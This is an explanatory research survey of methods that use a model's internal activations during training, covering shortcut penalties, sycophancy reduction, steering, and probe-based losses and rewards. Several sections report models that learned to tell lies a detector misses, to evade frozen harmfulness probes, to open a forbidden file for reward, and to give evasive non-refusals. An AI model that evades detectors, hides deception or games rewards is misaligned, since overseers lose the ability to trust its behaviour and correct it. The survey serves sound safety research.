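Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on a frozen medical-imaging model, using 1,152 X-rays from different patients. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 25 patients for each combination of disease and drain. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 33.3%. Training the same readout on balanced data, in which the drain did not predict the disease, raised this to 56.0%. A penalty along a drain direction computed from labelled images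 achieved most of that improvement.

The researchers then tried to find the shortcut without using the drain labels. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated diseased from healthy training images. They showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and asked it to score from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a false cue. One version of the prompt named drains as the problem, while a more general version asked about cues that weren't evidence of a collapsed lung, without mentioning drains. With the general prompt, the model gave high scores to features for drains, heart-monitor electrodes, printed text and image borders.

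The researchers then used the high-scoring features in place of labels. Within each disease group, they compared the 40% of images where these features were most active with the 40% where they were least active. The difference between the two means gave one direction, and they added up to seven more to cover drains in different positions. Several penalties that used these directions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data. Eight directions worked better than one, so the shortcut probably spanned more than one direction in activation space.

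This is a promising way to look for shortcuts that nobody has named, but the experiment was only partly automatic because it relied on drain labels. The researchers used the labels to select the 600 images for computing the directions, so that each disease group had equal numbers with and without drains. They also needed the labels to measure worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which they used to choose the penalty settings and the number of directions. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a single run's score by four points. An accuracy of 56% is still poor for a medical classifier, even if the shortcut is no longer the main reason.

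### Flattery that filtering could not find

In both image experiments, the researchers could point to the shortcut in the training examples, but they could not do so with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open language model, during direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training stage uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and teaches the model to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one. Blank and colleagues had already found that DPO made the model considerably more sycophantic. Sycophancy was measured by telling the model that its answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong and counting how often it changed the answer.

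A language model judge flagged fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of the flagged replies were rejected ones than chosen ones. Training on this data probably increases sycophancy because of how the pairs were made. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen replies, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and training on the contrast between them seems to pass on that difference even when the replies concern something else. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated a sycophancy direction, out of roughly 125,000, reduced sycophancy only slightly.

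The penalty acted on the model's preference between the two replies. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, they computed the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly and a user then objected. They subtracted the average activation in the 2,489 conversations where the model kept its answer from the average in the 2,217 where it gave in. They penalised reliance on this direction at layer 17 of 32 and recomputed the direction every 10 steps.

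Gradient times input kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO, while the average score on six benchmarks stayed close to that of the ordinary DPO model. It also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1. Most of the effect came from a small part of the network. The researchers copied five consecutive blocks of layers, ending at or just after the penalised layer, from the treated model into the ordinary DPO model. This recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and the average benchmark score stayed within 0.6 points.

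Other methods mostly reduced sycophancy by reducing learning, much as a lower learning rate would. These included filtering, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. The shuffle penalty also failed, although it had been the best version at the middle layer on Waterbirds. Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed methods need some trace of sycophancy in individual examples, whereas gradient times input changes the direction of the updates.

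An earlier Goodfire experiment fits this explanation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in a model by altering the training replies for 5% of prompts. These traits were plainly visible in particular examples, and both inoculation prompting and changing the reward substantially reduced them. Filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread thinly through the text.

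The sycophancy result is probably the strongest evidence for penalising internal reliance, because the simpler remedies had failed on the same data. But both the direction and the test came from challenged multiple-choice answers. A model might keep its answer when challenged on such questions and still praise a bad business plan. The failure of the shuffle version is also a practical problem, because an engineer could not have used the theory for linear readouts to choose between the versions.

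### Changing the activations during training

Two methods from 2025 alter the network's activations during training instead of adding a penalty. They stop altering the activations before anyone uses the model.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which deletes the concept during training. At each chosen layer, CAFT replaces the activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept. Later layers never receive the removed part, and no gradient passes through it, so the network has to fit the data in some other way.

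Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues, does nearly the opposite by adding the unwanted trait's vector during training, replacing h with h + αv. Suppose the training replies show flattery at a level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training would move the parameters until the model reached 5. If the added vector already supplies 5, training doesn't push the parameters in that direction, and the model returns to about 0 when the engineers remove the vector.

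The two methods need different knowledge in advance. CAFT starts with a trial run on the training data (Riché, Tan and colleagues, *Inoculation Adapters*, 2026). Engineers compare activations before and after this run, extract the main directions of change, and have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most strongly. They can discover an unwanted concept that they had not named, but only if the reader recognises it in those texts.

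Preventative steering needs a name for the trait but no trial run. Lambert notes that a program can extract the vector from a plain-language description of the trait. The program writes pairs of opposite instructions, samples replies to both, and subtracts the average activations of one set of replies from those of the other. This works best if the model can already show the trait when told to. A reliance penalty needs examples with and without the concept that ideally differ in no other way.

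The methods also differ in what they can fix. Fel and colleagues analyse a linear readout on fixed activations. If the readout already has a weight of 0.5 on the concept direction, that weight has no effect on the loss while CAFT deletes the concept, so it receives no gradient and is still 0.5 when the deletion stops. Steering adds the same amount to every output, which the readout can cancel by changing its constant b, so the best weights stay the same. A reliance penalty would push the 0.5 towards zero. Steering therefore seems better suited to a trait that training increases on all inputs, such as flattery, than to a shortcut that distinguishes between inputs. On OLMo, steering with the sycophancy direction did moderately well, though not as well as gradient times input.

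Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk compared CAFT and preventative steering in nine experiments, each with training data that taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one experiment, the model learned to answer in French from reckless advice about extreme sports. Such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. On average, preventative steering kept more of the wanted trait than CAFT did for the same reduction in the unwanted one, but the margins of error were wide.

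The comparison was somewhat uneven. In four of the nine experiments, Riché and colleagues kept the best of three steering vectors but made no such selection for CAFT. They also took CAFT's directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, not from a trial run on the real data. In three experiments, they picked traits that prompts could not reliably produce, such as writing in a cipher the model had never learned. The usual way of extracting a steering vector left no usable examples for these traits, so they had to relax its rules. Steering then worked in two of the three experiments.

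The paper's own method, the inoculation adapter, avoids this problem. It trains a small, removable set of parameters to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them while the model learns the task, and then discards them. The method suppressed the trait in all three hard cases, but it needs separate training data that show the unwanted trait on its own.

Stopping training earlier may be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before the misalignment appeared, so engineers could often use a version saved before that point. CAFT offered a better trade-off, but it required interpretability work on every new model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) automates much of that work by comparing the original model with a misaligned copy to find the internal features responsible. It then penalises those features, but only when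 training strengthens them in the harmful direction. Engineers must first produce the misaligned copy, but they don't have to name the concept.

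## How does a probe's score become a training signal?

A reliance penalty allows a network to keep representing a concept as long as its answer does not depend on that concept. Often, though, the problem is what a model writes or does, such as insulting people, inventing facts or opening a file it was told to leave alone. A probe that detects these problems in the activations already gives engineers a score to reduce. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) lists three places where earlier work put this score: the loss, the reward, or the labels on preference data. The choice determines what training can change and affects whether the model improves or only learns to evade the probe.

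### Loss, reward or label

The most direct method adds the score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small open language model, on toxic comments from online discussions. They wanted it to learn from the text without picking up the tone. Their loss was

L = L_LM + λ · p(h)

where L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, h is the average activation at layer 20, and p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that h is toxic. They held the probe fixed, but the gradient passed through it: the program worked out how p would change with h, and then how h would change with each of the model's parameters. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%, and training with the penalty raised it to 35%. With one run and 100 test prompts, that gap is three responses, so it could easily be noise.

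Libon and colleagues relied on the probe much more heavily. In their method, the model writes its own responses, and each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, where z is the probe's score and a positive score means harmful. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5, one with −0.4 adds 0.6, and one with −2 adds nothing, so training stops pushing a token's score down once it reaches −1, which is clearly on the harmless side. A KL penalty on ordinary requests keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original, but no other term in the loss specifies what a good response is.

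In reinforcement learning, engineers can subtract the probe's score from the task reward. Bhalla and colleagues write this as r′ = r − λs, where r is the task reward, s is the probe's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If nobody can write a task reward, the probe's score can serve as the whole reward.

The third method uses the probe only to prepare data. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, scored them all, and marked the least toxic one as chosen and the most toxic as rejected. They then ran DPO, which minimises

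−log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

for each pair. Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. Pairs picked by an ordinary text classifier did better, at 11%, but the same classifier also measured the result, which gave it an advantage.

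Labels can also be used in reinforcement learning. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label preference data. They trained some models with DPO and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward model in place of the labelling process. Reinforcement learning samples several responses to each question and rewards each one, while DPO learns from a single pair. Reinforcement learning therefore has many more chances to find responses that the detector wrongly passes.

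### Two ways to lower an average score

Some simple calculus shows what these methods can change. Let τ be a response, π_θ(τ) the probability that a model with parameters θ writes it, and c_θ(τ) the probe's score for it. The score has a θ because the probe reads activations that those same parameters produce. The average score is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(τ) · c_θ(τ)

summed over all possible responses. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives

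∇J = Σ c_θ(τ) ∇π_θ(τ) + Σ π_θ(τ) ∇c_θ(τ).

No program can list every response, so it has to estimate these sums from samples. The right-hand sum is already an average over responses, weighted by how often the model writes them. The left-hand one becomes an average as well if ∇π is replaced by π ∇log π, which is equal to it:

∇J = E[c_θ(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ)] + E[∇c_θ(τ)]

where E means the average over responses sampled from the model. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives the same split for any calculation that mixes random sampling with differentiable steps. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) confirms that the sampling part of the estimate stays valid when the quantity being averaged depends on the parameters too.

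The part with ∇log π, which can be called the sampling term, treats the score as a constant and makes high-scoring responses less likely. The part with ∇c, the activation term, changes the activations that a given response produces, so that the same text gets a lower score.

Suppose a model reads a forbidden file in half its responses, and the probe scores those responses 1 and all others 0, so the average score is 0.5. The sampling term can bring the average to zero by making the model stop reading the file. The activation term can also do this by lowering the score of file-reading responses from 1 to 0, without changing how often the model reads the file.

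The activation term can still improve behaviour. The model computes its next words from the activations that the probe reads, so removing a concept from them may also stop the model from acting on it. Researchers put a probe in the loss hoping for this effect, but whether it occurs depends on the set-up.

### Attached and detached scores

One instruction in the training code determines whether the gradient includes the activation term. If the program detaches the score, it treats the score as a constant when it computes the gradient, which leaves only the sampling term. If the score stays attached, gradients also flow back through the probe into the activations.

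For an attached score, the activation term also depends on how the program turns probe readings into a cost. In Fel and colleagues' version, each token's reading z passes through a cost function ρ, and the activation term is multiplied by the slope of ρ. Libon and colleagues use a cost whose slope is 1 for readings above −1 and 0 below, so every token still above that margin gets an equally strong push. The program can add up the costs over a response, average them, or keep only the largest. Keeping the largest is the natural choice when one bad action is enough to spoil a response, since averaging would dilute that action's cost among hundreds of harmless tokens.

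Some methods have no sampling term. When Wehner and Fritz added the probe to the loss, the text came from human commenters, so the penalty could only change the activations that the text produced. It is less clear whether the method of Libon and colleagues has a sampling term. Fel and colleagues describe it as keeping both terms, but the published loss is an average over responses that the model has already written, with no factor for how likely they were, and differentiating it seems to give only the activation term. DPO is at the other extreme, because the probe is used only before training starts and the model learns only which response to prefer.

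Even when the score is detached, so that no gradient passes through the probe, the same sentence can get a different score a hundred updates later. Each update changes the model's parameters, and this changes the activations that the probe scores.

### Reading the response with a frozen copy

Engineers can prevent this drift by keeping a copy of the model with its original parameters, θ₀. The policy writes a response, the program feeds the text through the copy, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score is then c_θ₀(τ), which does not depend on θ, so the activation term is zero. A given response also gets the same score at every stage of training. The policy can lower its score only by writing something else, although the new text could still fool the copy.

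With a fixed score for each response, it is also possible to say where training should end up. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β. After subtracting the probe's score, the best possible policy is

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp([r(τ) − λs(τ)]/β).

Suppose two responses were equally likely at the start and earn the same task reward, but have probe scores of 1 and 0. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the response that scored 1 ends up e² (about 7.4) times less likely than the other. Raising λ to 0.5 increases the factor to about 148. The penalty makes an unwanted response less likely but never impossible, and a stronger KL penalty weakens its effect.

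A frozen copy needs extra memory and computation. A more basic drawback is that the probe's score depends only on the text, so, like any output-based reward, it doesn't reflect how the policy arrived at a response. But the probe can use concepts the copy already represents, which may make it more accurate or less computationally demanding than other ways of grading the text.

### What a penalty does to a group of rollouts

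In practice, reinforcement learning rarely uses raw rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each one. The result is called the advantage. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which the example below leaves out.)

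Suppose a model attempts a task four times and succeeds twice. It achieves the first success by reading the forbidden file, and that attempt receives a penalty of 1 from the probe's score.

| Rollout | Task reward | Advantage | Reward after penalty | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds by reading the file | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Succeeds honestly | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
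| Fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

Without the penalty, training encourages both successful attempts equally. The penalty makes training discourage the file-reading attempt. It also lowers the group average from 0.5 to 0.25, so training encourages the honest attempt more strongly.

In this group, the penalty has to exceed two thirds to make the file-reading attempt's advantage negative. If it were 0.5, the advantage would still be 0.125, and training would go on encouraging the attempt, only more slowly. The penalty also works only while the model still sometimes behaves well. If all four attempts succeeded by reading the file and got the same penalty, all four advantages would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

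Fel and colleagues used a penalty like this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. One file contained the target, and the prompt told the model not to open it. Each rollout's score was the highest probe reading at any token, standardised within a group of 32. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting the score nearly eliminated this behaviour, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. The results were similar whether the score was detached, attached, or read from a separate frozen model. Discarding the offending rollouts worked in only one run out of three, perhaps because a discarded rollout has no negative advantage, so training doesn't directly make it less likely.

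A program can also calculate a separate penalty for each token. When Fel and colleagues trained models against harmfulness, each token's penalty was the sum of the scores from that token onwards, with later scores discounted by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.5 and three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and 4, their penalties are 1, 2 and 4. Training then also discourages the harmless-looking tokens that led up to the harmful one.

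### Rewarding a model for repairing false claims

The most detailed example of a probe used as a reward concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, another paper from Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B to make fewer hallucinations and to repair the rest. Checking a claim properly takes a strong model with web search, and the long answers in the study contained about 65 claims each, so checking every claim during training would be expensive. Prasad and colleagues instead collected a large set of labels once, trained probes to predict them from Gemma's activations, and used the probes' outputs as the reward.

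To collect the labels, they had Gemma write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about five million checkable claims, looked each one up twice, and found 23% of them unsupported. They then showed Gemma each unsupported claim again, with a note that a grader had questioned it, and had it write a short continuation maintaining, correcting or retracting the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

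These labels trained four probes:

- The localisation probe finds the tokens that make up each checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right claim.

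All four are more complex than a linear probe, since they use attention to combine information from many tokens.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, and the localisation and classification probes flag claims that are probably false. The policy then writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim, which form the group for computing advantages. The correction or retraction probe scores each repair. Every probe reads the activations of the frozen original model, so the score does not depend on the policy's own activations. Prasad and colleagues chose this design because they worried that the policy would learn to evade the probes, and they accept that it might still do so with longer training.

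A repair also has to be legible and substantive, which the original Gemma judges by reading the text. The paper describes the reward as the product of these two judgements and the probe's score, but the detailed rules differ slightly. An unreadable or badly formatted repair gets −0.2, and one that is vague or mentions the grader gets 0. Otherwise, a correction gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, and a retraction gets at most about 0.65 times as much. These checks are needed because the probes learned mainly to judge whether a repair succeeds. They had little training in marking down garbled text, since the label that covers it made up less than 1% of the graded retractions.

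Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a policy could collect steady rewards by retracting everything. To prevent this, the program subtracts an extra penalty from the score of every retraction and adjusts the penalty at each step to bring retractions toward 40% of repairs. If 70% of the repairs in a step are retractions, the penalty grows by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.06.

### Where the 58% comes from

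Prasad and colleagues report that the full system, which combines the trained model with a repair process that runs as it writes, reduces hallucinations by 58%. In the repair process, the probes flag claims as false, the model drafts 32 repairs for each, and the program inserts the best one into the text. The average number of false claims per answer shows what each part contributes.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
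|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that the repairs resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Using the trained model without the probes would give only the 10 points. The largest part of the 58% reduction comes from the model making fewer false claims after a repair appears in the text, apparently because reading its own correction makes it more careful. This effect does not require training, since the original Gemma with the same probes and inserted repairs already had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for roughly the other half.

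Reinforcement learning achieved more than simpler uses of the same labels. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded repairs, the full system reached 39%, and the model by itself hallucinated as much as before. Reading Gemma's activations also worked better than asking it to grade repairs in words. Selecting the best of 256 repairs written by the original model resolved about 34% of the false claims the probes had flagged when the selection used probe scores, compared with 22% when it used Gemma's own ratings. The activations evidently contained information that Gemma's ratings did not reliably reflect.

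The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it did not improve its record by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But it learned to abandon flagged claims too easily. The probes wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model kept more than a third of these, while the trained model abandoned essentially all of them, probably because the reward rules never reward the policy for keeping a claim. The 13-point figure already accounts for this damage, but a user who reads a confident retraction of a true statement is still worse off. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken repair near the beginning derailed the rest of the text.

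Gemini also graded the final results, with much the same prompts used for the training labels, so the system may have partly learned Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to guard against this.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, about 90 times less than the $344,064 that Gemini's web searches would have cost. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, labelling the claims and grading the repairs would add very roughly $58,000, making the probes about five or six times cheaper than Gemini for a single run. The larger saving applies to later runs that can reuse the probes.

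### Matching activations instead of scoring them

Engineers can also use activations to guide training without a probe, if they have examples of the activations they want or want to avoid. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known method of this kind, representation rerouting, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, with negative values set to zero. The loss reaches zero when the activations are perpendicular, so the model can no longer continue the harmful text in the usual way and tends to produce nonsense. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the activations, which keeps them close. The weight on the harmful-text loss falls by half during training, while the weight on the ordinary-text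 loss rises from zero to match it.

Averaged over a range of attacks, Llama-3-8B complied with 3.8% of harmful requests, down from 38.1%, while its score on a test of general conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Later attacks designed against defences of this kind have bypassed them. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proves that the rerouting loss is a special case of the triplet loss, an established method that pulls an activation towards one example and pushes it away from another.

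Activation consistency training moves a model's activations toward a target rather than away from a direction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a plain question with a version that contains a distraction, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on the distracting version and the original model's activations on the plain one. It covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching all the tokens made training unstable. Gradients do not flow through the plain-prompt activations, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving them toward the activations on the distracting version.

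Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the plain-prompt activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the distracting prompt. This increased how often the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training increased it to 64%. Across models, this training reduced sycophancy about as well as a simpler method that trains the model to write the same answer to both prompts.

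Training on answers, the simpler method, protected much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on answers and 38.1% after training on activations. Training on activations left the model more useful, since it still answered 88% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 76% after training on answers. Irpan and colleagues had expected training on activations either to fail or to work far better than training on answers, but neither happened. When they trained Gemma 3 4B on answers to reduce sycophancy, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart, even though its answers became more alike.

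## When does training against a detector improve behaviour, and when does it teach evasion?

A low detector score after training can mean the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to evade the detector. Researchers have to measure the behaviour separately to find out which, usually with a judge that reads the model's answers and was not used in training. Studies since 2025 have done this for lying, harmful answers, toxicity and reward hacking, and have found both outcomes.

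### An experiment in which undetected lies pay

Cundy and Gleave designed a setting that rewards evasion. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, the model runs an entertainment app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

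The experiment imitates a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer lies because they don't notice them, and expensive reviewers, who recognise every lie but can't check every answer. A lie detector decides which answers go to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave trained this detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on 5% of the examples. Its AUROC is 0.993, but the share of lies it catches depends on how many false alarms the company accepts. It catches about 68% of lies when it flags 0.1% of truthful answers and about 91% when it flags 1%. To catch more than 99%, it must flag over 10% of truthful answers.

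An undetected lie scores 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these scores into simulated choices between two answers. The probability that a reviewer prefers an answer with score a to one with score b is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

A reviewer therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and a detected lie with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, but that would require a score gap of about three points, and the gap is two. Using 12%, a detector that catches 80% of lies produces labels that favour the lie in about 24% of pairs.

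Cundy and Gleave trained some models on these labelled pairs with DPO and others with GRPO, which used eight answers to each question and a reward model trained on the same pairs. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

The GRPO model lied in 8% of its answers when trained against a detector that caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught only 57%. The original Llama model lied in 22%. The increase was abrupt, with GRPO models lying in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below roughly 70%, and nearly all of those lies got past the detector. DPO models also lied more as the detector got worse, but the increase was gradual, and they lied in under 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates.

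### Why accuracy, exploration and the KL penalty decide the outcome

The scores alone don't explain why the GRPO models lied. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model can't tell which ones will escape, a lie earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth earns when t is above one third. At a detection rate of 57%, such a lie earns about 0.29, so the model that lied 93% of the time must have learned to tell lies that the detector misses.

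The more accurate the detector, the fewer undetected lies the training data contain. Among 60,000 deceptive answers, a detector that catches 57% misses about 26,000, while one that catches 95% misses about 3,000. With so few examples, the reward model has trouble learning what an undetected lie looks like, so the policy cannot learn it from the reward model. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model, which learned from the true scores instead of the simulated choices. By their estimate, the detection rate needed for honesty rose from about 60% to about 75%. The final policy was less honest because the stronger reward model represented the detector's weaknesses more accurately.

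Exploration matters because the policy has to find lies that the detector misses, and GRPO gives it many more chances to do so than DPO. DPO trains on pairs that other models wrote in advance, so the policy can learn that reviewers sometimes prefer lies but gets little information about which ones. One DPO model, trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies, lied 15% of the time, even though its labels favoured the lie in about 23% of pairs (the corrected figure).

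The KL penalty helped because the reference model in this experiment rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero. When the penalty's strength β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at 0.001 every answer followed the same stock template. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught 91% of lies, and almost none under DPO.

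A KL penalty does not remove the incentive to lie. Under the formula for the best possible policy in the previous section, an extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response relative to the alternative by e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The penalty can therefore keep a model honest only if the reference model almost never produces lies that the detector misses, or if training stops before the policy finds them.

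Half of the answers in the experiment's dataset were lies, which is unrealistic and makes the whole scheme look more effective. With a detector that caught 80% of the lies, the expensive reviewers checked 54,600 of the 120,000 answers, including those needed to train the detector. Checking the same number of answers at random would catch about 46% of lies, and a lie would then receive an average reward of about 0.64. (Cundy and Gleave give −0.29, but their formula yields 0.64.) The detector lowers that average to −0.4, but truthful answers receive 1, so random checks would also have favoured honesty. The detector would matter more if lies were rarer, because it would flag fewer answers, and checking that many at random would miss most of the lies.

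### Frozen and updated probes

Cundy and Gleave used their detector only to label data. Libon and colleagues put a probe in the loss, where the gradient can change the activations directly, and compared a frozen probe with one they kept updating. They wanted to reduce harmful behaviour in an early version of Mistral 7B with no safety training and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They kept training the second probe after every change to the model, using the model's new activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers.

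The models soon evaded the frozen probes. The probes' loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together to the harmless side of each probe's fixed boundary. A probe updated during training followed this shift, turning by as much as 90 degrees over the run, so its loss continued to measure the difference between harmful and harmless text.

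The table shows how harmful the models' answers were on 40 dangerous requests not used in training. The scale, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). Libon and colleagues chose each trained model from the versions that kept at least 95% of the original average score on three tests of general ability. They trained the DPO models on 750 pairs for comparison.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
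|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Fitting a new probe after each step worked about as well as updating the old one, so the probe mainly needed to match the current model.

### Harmless answers that are not refusals

The trained models stopped helping with dangerous requests, but at most 1% of their responses were explicit refusals. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Many more, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text.

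The loss doesn't specify what a good answer would be, and both models rarely refused anything at the start, so training could not easily lead to refusals. A recipe is safer than bomb instructions, but a plain refusal lets the user know what happened, and a developer who sees broken text may not be able to tell a safety measure from a fault. The models didn't become overcautious, though, since they refused at most 6% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous.

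Further tests gave mixed evidence about how deep the change went. A common method for removing refusals raised the harmfulness score of the ordinary, safety-trained Llama 3 from 0.09 to 0.76. It changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07, but these models hardly relied on refusals anyway. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the score of the Llama model trained with 16 probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama 3 went only from 0.11 to 0.12. A company that customises such a model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo its safety training by accident.

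The honesty results were cleaner. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and suppressed records, while the trained one objected that the fossils are real. The answers stayed coherent and on topic. But Libon and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its score on these same 100 prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

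### Using the score as a reward instead

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment in November 2026 with the score in the reward. They computed a concept direction for harmfulness as a difference of means and read it from a frozen copy of the original model. On a standard set of dangerous requests, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 for both Mistral and Llama. When they ran Libon and colleagues' updated linear probe themselves, harmfulness fell to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama. None of the many strengths they tried for that probe loss brought harmfulness below 0.15 while the model kept 95% of its general ability and answered at least 80% of safe requests.

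The reward made the models refuse more, including 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for the probe loss. These figures understate how often the models refuse safe requests, because Fel and colleagues used the same requests to choose which version of each model to keep. On held-out safe requests, the Mistral model answered 67% after training with the reward, compared with 91% both before training and after training with the probe loss.

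It's not clear that the frozen-copy reward beats the best probe loss. Fel and colleagues compared it with a single linear probe, but Libon and colleagues had got better results with 16 non-linear probes. On the dangerous requests that both studies used, the 16 probes scored 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama, and the frozen-copy reward scored 0.01 and 0.03. The scores come from separate experiments and may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that any difference between the methods is small.

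The frozen copy succeeded where the frozen probe failed because changes to the policy's activations don't affect the copy's score. Freezing may not be necessary. The reward worked about as well when Fel and colleagues read the direction from the changing policy and recomputed it after every update, as long as no gradient passed through the score.

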